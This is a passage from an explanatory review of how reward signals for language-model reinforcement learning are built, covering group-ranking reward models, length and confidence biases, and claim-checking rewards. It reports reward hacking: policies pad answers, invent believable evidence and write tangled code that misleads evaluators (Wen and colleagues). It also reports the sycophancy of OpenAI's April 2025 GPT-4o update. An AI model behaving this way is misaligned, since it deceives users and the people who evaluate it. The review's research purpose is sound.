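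Son and colleagues did better without asking for a rating. They gave each solution to a model as a worked example and measured how well the model then solved closely related problems with known answers. The AUC rose from 71 to 80 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 69 to 71 for the larger Qwen model. The method depends on having such related problems, and the mathematicians were paid about $600 for each problem they wrote, including its variants and reference solutions. It's hard to see what could replace these problems for an essay question.

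### Scoring answers side by side

Yang and colleagues propose fixing this by showing the reward model all the answers at once. Their Group Relative Reward Model, or GRRM, reads the source text and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and gives each a score that agrees with the ranking. They built it from Qwen2.5-7B, using about 18,800 Chinese-English examples labelled by Gemini-2.5-Pro. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the share of translation pairs it ordered correctly.

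Scoring translations in groups improved their ranking as well as the spread of scores. Across the external test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the reference ranking on 56 per cent of pairs when it scored translations singly and on 70 per cent when it scored them together. DeepSeek-R1 went from 52 to 68 per cent, and random guessing would agree on 40 per cent. The largest gain came on a set of difficult sentences full of idioms, slang and technical terms, where Gemini went from 51 to 89 per cent. Each test in that set compared an expert's translation with one from a weaker model, and the expert's always counted as better. A judge that gave both the top score was therefore marked wrong, so an unknown part of the gain comes from breaking ties and the rest from correcting the order of other pairs.

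Yang and colleagues then trained the same Qwen2.5-7B translation model with different rewards. BLEURT is an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The single-answer reward model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained to score one translation at a time. The table below gives marks out of 100 from GPT-OSS-120B, which was given a human reference.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | Difficult sentences, Chinese to English |
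|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 | 80.76 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 | 83.35 |
| Single-answer reward model | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 | 84.25 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 | 87.30 |

The single-answer reward climbed quickly towards its maximum early in training, while GRRM's reward rose slowly and kept varying below it. But the collapse from 65.71 to 8.15 happened because the policy often wrote English when the task called for another language, and the single-answer reward model didn't mark this down enough to stop it. Failing to penalise such an obvious fault would matter on any scale, so the collapse isn't good evidence of saturation.

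When the target language was English, the wrong-language failure couldn't occur, and the gap between the two rewards was less than a point on ordinary text and about three points on difficult sentences. BLEURT, which also scores translations one at a time, came within two points of GRRM on the seven other languages. So group scoring seems to have a real but moderate benefit, apart from avoiding the wrong-language failure.

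GRRM's reward curves also need careful interpretation, because its scores are relative to the other translations in the group. A policy that improves all its translations together may therefore not earn higher scores. Relative scoring would tend to keep the curve below the ceiling whether or not the reward was good.

Group scoring has several drawbacks. GRRM was trained on groups of two to four answers, and Yang and colleagues warn that its rankings may get worse in much larger groups. It writes one comparison per group, which takes less computation than writing a separate evaluation of every answer but is still slower than a reward model that outputs a number directly. Yang and colleagues also note that the best of four poor translations may get a high score, a problem GRPO has with any scoring method.

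### Turning comparisons into rewards

Other researchers ask the judge only which of two answers is better, then build a reward from the verdicts. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The probability such a model assigns to its verdict is commonly used as a score, but after the reasoning it is usually close to 0 or 1. In one such model, 42 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46 per cent were above 0.9, so most answers' scores bunched near the two extremes.

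RRC (ranking-based reward construction) counts wins instead. In the first version, the reward model compares every pair of answers to a question, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. With four answers and consistent verdicts, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

No two answers tie under this scheme, but the advantages are the same whether the four answers differ greatly or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect how much better one answer is, because a much better answer beats more of its competitors. That holds only when other answers fall between the two. The best answer gets one more win than the second best even if they are nearly identical, so a nearly random verdict changes the policy as much as a certain one. Taking the majority of eight verdicts on each pair makes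 such chance outcomes rarer.

In the second version, the reward model compares each answer with anchors, a fixed set of answers written by another model. Close answers can then tie, which is reasonable, but if the policy improves until every answer beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and saturate again. More anchors helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and 256 sometimes did slightly worse than a smaller number.

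With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the probability reward reached a win rate of 35.8 per cent on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark in which a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. Counting wins among the answers raised it to 38.7 per cent, using anchors to 39.4, and using anchors with eight votes to 41.3. The extra reward-model calls don't explain these gains. With a smaller reward model and the same number of calls for each method, the ranking rewards reached 36.4 and 35.8 per cent, while two ways of pooling repeated verdicts into a probability reward reached 32.8 and 30.1.

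Training took 10.5 hours with the probability reward, 13.2 with all pairs and 10.6 with anchors. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the way to save comparisons, but their main runs use eight answers and eight anchors, which requires 64 comparisons, against 28 for all pairs. Anchors save comparisons only when they are few relative to the number of answers.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers in pairs and gives different rewards for wide and narrow margins. The judge, an unmodified Qwen3-235B, first lists the differences between two answers. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and marks each from −2 to +2 according to which answer does better. A script takes the weighted average. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the marks are +1, 0 and −2, the result is (3 + 0 − 2) / 6, or about +0.17, a slight preference for the first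 answer.

To save time in training, the judge compares every other answer in a group with one answer drawn at random from it. For eight answers this takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but every reward in the group then depends on which answer was drawn. When testing the judge on benchmarks, Jia and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded "same" if the verdicts contradicted each other. This takes twice as many comparisons, but it turns unreliable verdicts into ties, which do less harm in GRPO than random winners.

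Jia and colleagues' system matched human preferences better when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them singly, averaging 89.4 against 86.1 per cent over four benchmarks. They then trained an in-house Alibaba model with each of three rewards. Its average score on five tests was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with their system scoring answers singly, and 71.3 with the pairwise version. About 70 per cent of the pairwise version's gain over the ordinary reward model came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, another of the five, fell by a point.

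### What a better ranking cannot repair

Side-by-side judging can expose an error that a judge would miss when scoring answers one at a time. When the two bread answers are compared, their disagreement about the fridge is obvious. But a judge that shares the common false belief about fridges will prefer the wrong answer, and the policy will learn to repeat the false claim. If the judge had scored the two answers separately, they might have tied. If all eight answers recommend the fridge, comparing them won't reveal the error through disagreement.

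Tests with answer keys give some idea of how much more ranking improves accuracy than other rewards do. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Wang and colleagues' model scored 55.4 before reinforcement learning and 51.4 after training with the probability reward. The ranking rewards brought it back to about 55, or about 57 with eight votes. Its mathematics scores rose much more, from 38.8 to between 46 and 49. Jia and colleagues' model scored 79.1 on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after training with pairwise comparisons, and 78.9 after training with the ordinary reward model. Both knowledge tests have short answers, so they don't measure how many false claims the models make over several paragraphs. With anchors and eight votes, Wang and colleagues' model gained 14 points on AlpacaEval2, where another model judges the answers, and 1.5 points on MMLU-Redux.

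## Length, fluency and confidence in place of accuracy

Training on a reward can raise a judge's scores much more than it raises the model's knowledge, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. This can happen even when the judge is consistent and rarely gives two answers the same score, because it may be ranking answers by a feature that only tends to accompany quality. Longer answers often cover more, and people who know a subject often write about it fluently and confidently. Features like these are confounders when they affect the score and are hard to separate from quality.

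### Why training breaks the link

Suppose a reward model learns from people's choices between ordinary answers, in which each correct point takes about 50 words. Longer answers contain more correct points, so the model can predict the choices well by adding 1 to the score for every 50 words. It would also do well on a benchmark of ordinary answers, so the benchmark wouldn't show that the model ignores the content.

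A policy trained on this score can raise its reward on the Moon question by 1 either by explaining that the Moon's orbit is tilted or by adding 50 words that restate the answer. Restating works on every question, while explaining the tilt works only if the policy knows about it and one of its sampled answers mentions it. Padding therefore appears in more of the samples than the explanation does, and the updates make it more common. As it spreads, length stops predicting content in the policy's answers, but the reward model still adds 1 for every 50 words. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann gives as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

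A score that rewards length, fluency or confidence in place of accuracy pushes the policy in the same direction every time, as would a judge that always took off a point for a missing introduction. It can therefore do more damage than a noisy score that picks the better answer just as often.

### What human raters respond to

Many reward models learn from people's choices, so some of the confounders come from those people's judgements. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. The experts made 260 judgements, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 by non-expert crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT,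 OpenAI's question-answering model.

The experts mentioned factual correctness 36 times and the crowdworkers 20. Completeness was a deciding reason 12 times for the experts and 6 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers cared more about brevity and specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

One expert marked an answer down for wrongly claiming that blood thinners break up clots. The WebGPT crowdworkers mostly checked claims against documents supplied with the answer, so they could miss errors that the documents didn't cover. But the size of the gap between the two groups is uncertain, because they judged different questions and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which gave the experts more room to mention factual correctness.

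The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attributed this to experts weighing completeness, correctness and clarity differently, and recommended rating these qualities separately instead of asking for one overall preference.

Later projects took up the recommendation. In *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators judged factuality and completeness against a reference answer, since almost all the answers were already very fluent. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts marked the faulty phrases and sentences in answers to 698 questions, because an overall preference doesn't reveal individual errors. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three research reports by preference and separately assessed relevance,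 recall and citations. Agreement between experts was 55 per cent, so specialists still differ about longer and more recent texts.

Xu and colleagues relied on the reasons that raters gave. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instead estimated which errors affected raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using their own idea of quality. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and a statistical model estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered them much less.

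Asking raters about errors separately didn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some texts paired with requests that the texts didn't answer. This mismatch doesn't change whether a text's claims are true, and the instructions told raters to judge truth in absolute terms, but the raters still marked these texts as having more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a text, which then influences all their later judgements.

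Hosking and colleagues then tested the effect of confidence. For another 1,500 texts, they added a hidden instruction to the model's prompt, for example to write in a cautious and uncertain way, or authoritatively and persuasively. They also checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they had more. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

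Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). That alone doesn't show that a confident tone raises the score, since better answers may also sound more confident. The error-checking experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone on purpose.

There is less evidence on whether training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary.

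### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers to test whether a policy learns to exploit such weaknesses. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward imitates human judgements.

In the reading task, the policy got a question about a long story or article and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct using the passage and the policy's argument. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, so the evaluators could only skim them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

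The policies were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each first trained to imitate good examples. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask any question and compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. People judged 250 outputs from each policy before and after it was trained with these rewards.

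| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were.

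After training, the reading policy invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The untrained policy sometimes argued for both options, which made its wrong answers easier to spot. The programming policy wrote more tangled, less readable code after training. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained policy's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead in a control run, correctness went up and evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the ordinary training.

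A later examination of the code weakens these results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. In a rerun of the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter to about 98 per cent of questions.

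Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but went back to shortened passages and a reward model that wasn't given them, the policy did little better than guessing. They lacked the resources to rerun the other settings, and they did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut short, which probably matters less.

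Wen and colleagues defended the design in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training systems commonly cut long inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check long sources.

Their second argument has some force for general quality scores. A judge that rates an essay without looking anything up is much like a reward model that never sees the passage, because both can respond only to how convincing the text sounds. But a policy that can't see the information it needs is a poor model of ordinary training, because it can't learn to be right even with a perfect judge, so the numbers in the table probably overstate the effect.

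The rerun also counts against a simple version of the claim that general scores limit accuracy. Its reward model was trained on broad preferences about chatbot answers, and training with it still raised correctness by 23 points. Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model access to the passage again in the same step, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The task is also much easier to score than an essay, because it has only two options and the passage determines which is right.

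### How much of the reward is length

Length is the easiest confounder to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, on three preference datasets and examined how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. WebGPT contains crowdworkers' choices between long answers, Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions.

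Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and comparing rewards within each band before and after training. Suppose short answers score 0.3 and long ones 0.9, both before and after training. If the policy goes from writing only short answers to writing only long ones, its average reward rises by 0.6, although answers of the same length score no higher than before. Only gains within a band count as improvement in something other than length.

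| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of the reward model's score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Stack's answers were already near the maximum length before training, so the policy had little room to make them longer. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands, so Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a stronger penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, which kept answers shorter. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 57 per cent on Stack and 19 per cent on RLCD. The shares changed with the penalty, so they depend on the training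 settings, but length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

Human preferences lean only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward models' scores follow length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learn. The models learned little from most of the training pairs, and those on which they became confident were mostly pairs where the longer answer had won. They also made confident mistakes, usually by choosing the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5 per cent of the time, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer one. This seems inconsistent with the brevity that WebGPT crowdworkers gave as a reason for their choices, although Xu and colleagues looked at only 50 of their justifications.

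Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer's length, len(*y*), equals a target *L*, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models then compared each trained policy with the policy before training. Policies trained with the length reward won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 on Stack and 64 on RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for policies trained with the learned reward models.

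Raters' preference for long answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the untrained policy and kept the longest, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Without the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, that policy's win rate on WebGPT and RLCD fell to nearly even. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition and pushed the policy towards adding description. Part of the gain from longer answers may therefore be a real gain in content, which the experiment doesn't measure.

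These results come from small models in 2023, and judges have become much stronger since. Length can still affect them, though. In Fahimi and colleagues' test, the top-scoring model broke the word limit most often. The problem extends beyond general scores, because a checklist that credits each point and deducts nothing for extra text also favours longer answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

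Broad approval has also been part of the reward for a widely used product. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of candour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

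In explaining the cause, OpenAI names several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

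A thumbs-up is a very general quality score. It has two possible values, applies to any question, and comes from a user who often asked because they didn't know the answer. But OpenAI hasn't said how heavily it weighted these ratings, and it did not publish a test of their effect alone. Its account also describes a change in how the model treated people, not a rise in false claims.

The tests before release used similar signals. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the model. They seemed to like it, and other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Measuring user approval is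 unlikely to reveal the problem if a policy has learned to please users.

Chandna and colleagues doubt Wen and colleagues' experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish user feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, who have less reason to prefer answers that agree with them.

### Correcting for length

Developers can penalise longer answers in the reward. Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to length. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, training worked and produced answers of 72 tokens instead of 94, but these shorter answers won only 44 per cent of comparisons against answers from ordinary training.

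Other corrections gave mixed results. The table shows average length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against the policy from ordinary training, which by definition scores 50 per cent. Dashes mark runs without a usable result.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
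| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the frozen copy | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Leaving out very long answers | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Preference data balanced for length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Leaving out long answers on WebGPT shortened answers by over a hundred tokens with almost no loss of quality. Another approach is to balance the reward model's training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. On Stack, this produced answers shorter than the untrained policy's and a higher win rate than ordinary training. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model picked the preferred answer 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing, so the bias there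 doesn't come only from longer answers winning more often in the training pairs.

Each mismatched pair contains an answer to the right question, labelled better, and an answer to a different question, labelled worse. On WebGPT, these pairs cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 without making it worse at predicting preferences, and answers fell from 230 tokens to 139 with hardly any loss in win rate. No correction worked well on all three collections. The simulated raters may themselves be biased towards longer answers, so some of the losses in the table may be smaller than they look.

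Length-controlled scoring leaves the reward model alone and removes the effect of length from its scores, either by comparing answers only with others of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did in their analysis, or by subtracting the average effect of length:

$$s_i' = s_i - b\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of answer *i*, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is its length, ℓ̄ is the average length in the group, and *b* is the amount each extra word usually adds to the score. Suppose an answer with two of the four points about the Moon takes 100 words and scores 6, and an accurate answer with all four takes 200 words and scores 8. If the average length is 150 words and *b* is 0.02, the correction adds 1 to the shorter answer's score and subtracts 1 from the longer one's, so both get 7.

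In this case, the extra words deserved their score because they supplied the two missing points, but the length correction treats them like padding. Distinguishing useful content from padding requires a separate measure of content. The correction also doesn't address other confounders. A false sentence that sounds certain is about as long as a cautious true one, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from length can still gain it from confidence.

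Another approach is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and use the average or the lowest score. The lowest is more cautious, because an answer must then score well with every model. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, for example when only one overrates an unusual phrase, but it helps much less when they share a bias. Singhal and colleagues' three reward models learned from crowdworkers, upvotes and model-written replies, and all three favoured longer answers.

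Large general-purpose judges may share mistakes too. When Gehrmann tested how well language models judge whether summaries are faithful to their sources, several matched the human label 70 to 74 per cent of the time. Two judges with that success rate and unrelated mistakes would agree with each other about 60 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89 per cent of the time. Gehrmann infers that they look for similar features in the text. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since the human raters often disagreed with one another, and two good judges would both disagree with a wrong label. If the rest are the judges' own mistakes, averaging the two judges would correct few of them.

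## False claims and missing content

Even a judge with no bias toward long or confident answers would miss errors that cannot be detected from the text alone. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) quotes a sentence in which PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, states that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Wikipedia dates this to November 2020. The false sentence is as clear, relevant and specific as a true one, so a reader without the source has no reason to doubt it.

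Omissions are harder to notice than false claims because the judge has no sentence to doubt. The Moon question listed the parts to cover, so a careful judge could see that the short answer skips the eclipses. A request for someone's biography has no such list, and an answer that leaves out the book that made the person famous reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

A judge that only reads the response has to rely on its memory to notice false claims and missing content. When it knows the subject well, the claims it finds plausible are mostly true. On other subjects, it will probably find the policy's false claims plausible, because the two learned from similar text and are likely to know least about the same subjects. When Min and colleagues checked ChatGPT's biographies, Wikipedia supported about 80 per cent of the claims about the best-known people and 16 per cent of those about the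 most obscure.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual remedy is to look the claims up. Min and colleagues split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, since 40 per cent of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported information. Freelancers then compared each fact with Wikipedia. If *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of facts in answer *y* and *C* is the source, the score is

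$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

This is accuracy, with Wikipedia standing in for the truth. ChatGPT averaged 58 per cent and PerplexityAI 71.

The human checking cost about $4 per biography, far too much for a training run that scores many thousands of answers. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, in which language models split the text, retrieve passages and judge each fact. It estimated a model's average score with an error below 2 per cent. But training requires accurate scores for individual answers, which an accurate average doesn't guarantee.

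Splitting text into separate facts also distorts the score a little, because one mistake can count several times. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok that can become seven "facts", six of which mostly repeat one another.

A more serious limit, which Min and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score ignores what an answer leaves out. It also excludes refusals, and ChatGPT refused 14 per cent of the requests.

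### Claim checks as a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned claim checking into a reward for GRPO. They used VeriScore, a later method that checks claims with Google Search. If VeriScore finds *T* claims in an answer, *F* of them supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \,\mathbf{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is accuracy, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards supported detail, and the last adds μ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

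The added 1 also penalises short answers. The short Moon answer gets 2/3 and the long one 4/6, so they tie on the first term. Any weight on detail then puts the long answer ahead, even though it contains a false sentence.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, with a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end graphics processors.

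The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on good examples and then with different weights in the reward. The results are averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers, and GPT-4o decided the wins.

| Reward | Accuracy | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
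| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version cut unsupported claims substantially and raised the number of supported ones. But the most accurate model lost most of its comparisons with the untrained model. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Counting supported claims doesn't separate such facts from the ones the reader wanted.

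Chen and colleagues chose the version with accuracy and preference, so their main model uses no detail term. They didn't train a model on the preference term alone, so the table doesn't show how well a general judgement works by itself. They also didn't have people check the results, and they used VeriScore for both the training reward and the test, although in different implementations.

### Checking only the most doubtful claim

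Wu and colleagues' method, RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), needs far fewer checks, and they compare it with a reward that only reads the text. The policy writes ten biographies of each person. A second language model, the critic, reads each biography and picks out the claim it rates most likely to be wrong, four times per biography. An external checker confirms that the biography contains the claim, so that the critic can't gain by inventing one, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.

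The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the policy gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. Both models then learn by DPO, the policy from pairs of passing and failing biographies and the critic from pairs of correct and mistaken accusations.

One biography described the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic wrongly objected to the statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York rather than a mosque.

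The critic relies on memory to choose which claims to check, so any false claim it doesn't flag will survive. But the checker can overrule the critic, whereas a judge's own assessment would be final. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, accuracy started at 61.9 per cent and ended slightly lower, at 60.7 per cent.

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two other rewards, ArmoRM and FactTune-FS. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores an answer by reading it, and FactTune-FS checks every claim. They trained on 120 topics and tested on 50, with answer length fixed. The table shows accuracy.

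| Training | Qwen3-8B, four-sentence biographies | Qwen3-8B, eight-sentence biographies | Qwen3-4B, eight-sentence biographies | Qwen3-4B, eight sentences on medical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 65.3% | 61.9% | 90.9% |
| ArmoRM | 65.4% | 72.3% | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| FactTune-FS | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| RLAC | 79.6% | 88.9% | 81.7% | 95.5% |

Training with ArmoRM raised accuracy in three of the four settings, so a general quality score is at least partly related to accuracy. But its gains on biographies were much smaller than those from checking claims, and accuracy fell in the four-sentence setting. On common medical conditions, where the untrained model was already right about nine times in ten, ArmoRM achieved more than half of RLAC's gain. This fits the idea that plausibility is a good guide to truth on subjects that models know well.

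RLAC's lead over FactTune-FS is only one to four points. Over three repeated runs on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B, it averaged 83.1 per cent (standard deviation 1.6) against 79.3 (1.7), a suggestive difference for so few runs. Its clearer advantage is that it uses fewer checks, about 77,000 against about 439,000 for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B.

The critic has to keep learning for this to work. With a frozen critic, Qwen3-4B reached 82.5 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the full method's 81.7, but it did so partly by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 19.6 for the untrained model and 21.6 for the full method.

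### Five rewards for grounding and coverage

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by training the same models with five rewards. One of the two pure rewards, the grounding reward *G*, is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The coverage reward *C* uses a list of key points for each question, some required and some optional. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash each wrote a list, and a third model merged them. If an answer covers *r<sub>c</sub>* of the *r<sub>t</sub>* required points and *o<sub>c</sub>* of the *o<sub>t</sub>* optional ones,

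$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if a required point is missing} \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if no required point is missing} \end{cases}$$

An answer that covers all the required points but no optional ones gets a *C* of 0.8. If all four Moon points are required, the short answer gets a *G* of 1 and a *C* of 0.4, and the long answer gets a *G* of 0 and a *C* of 0.8.

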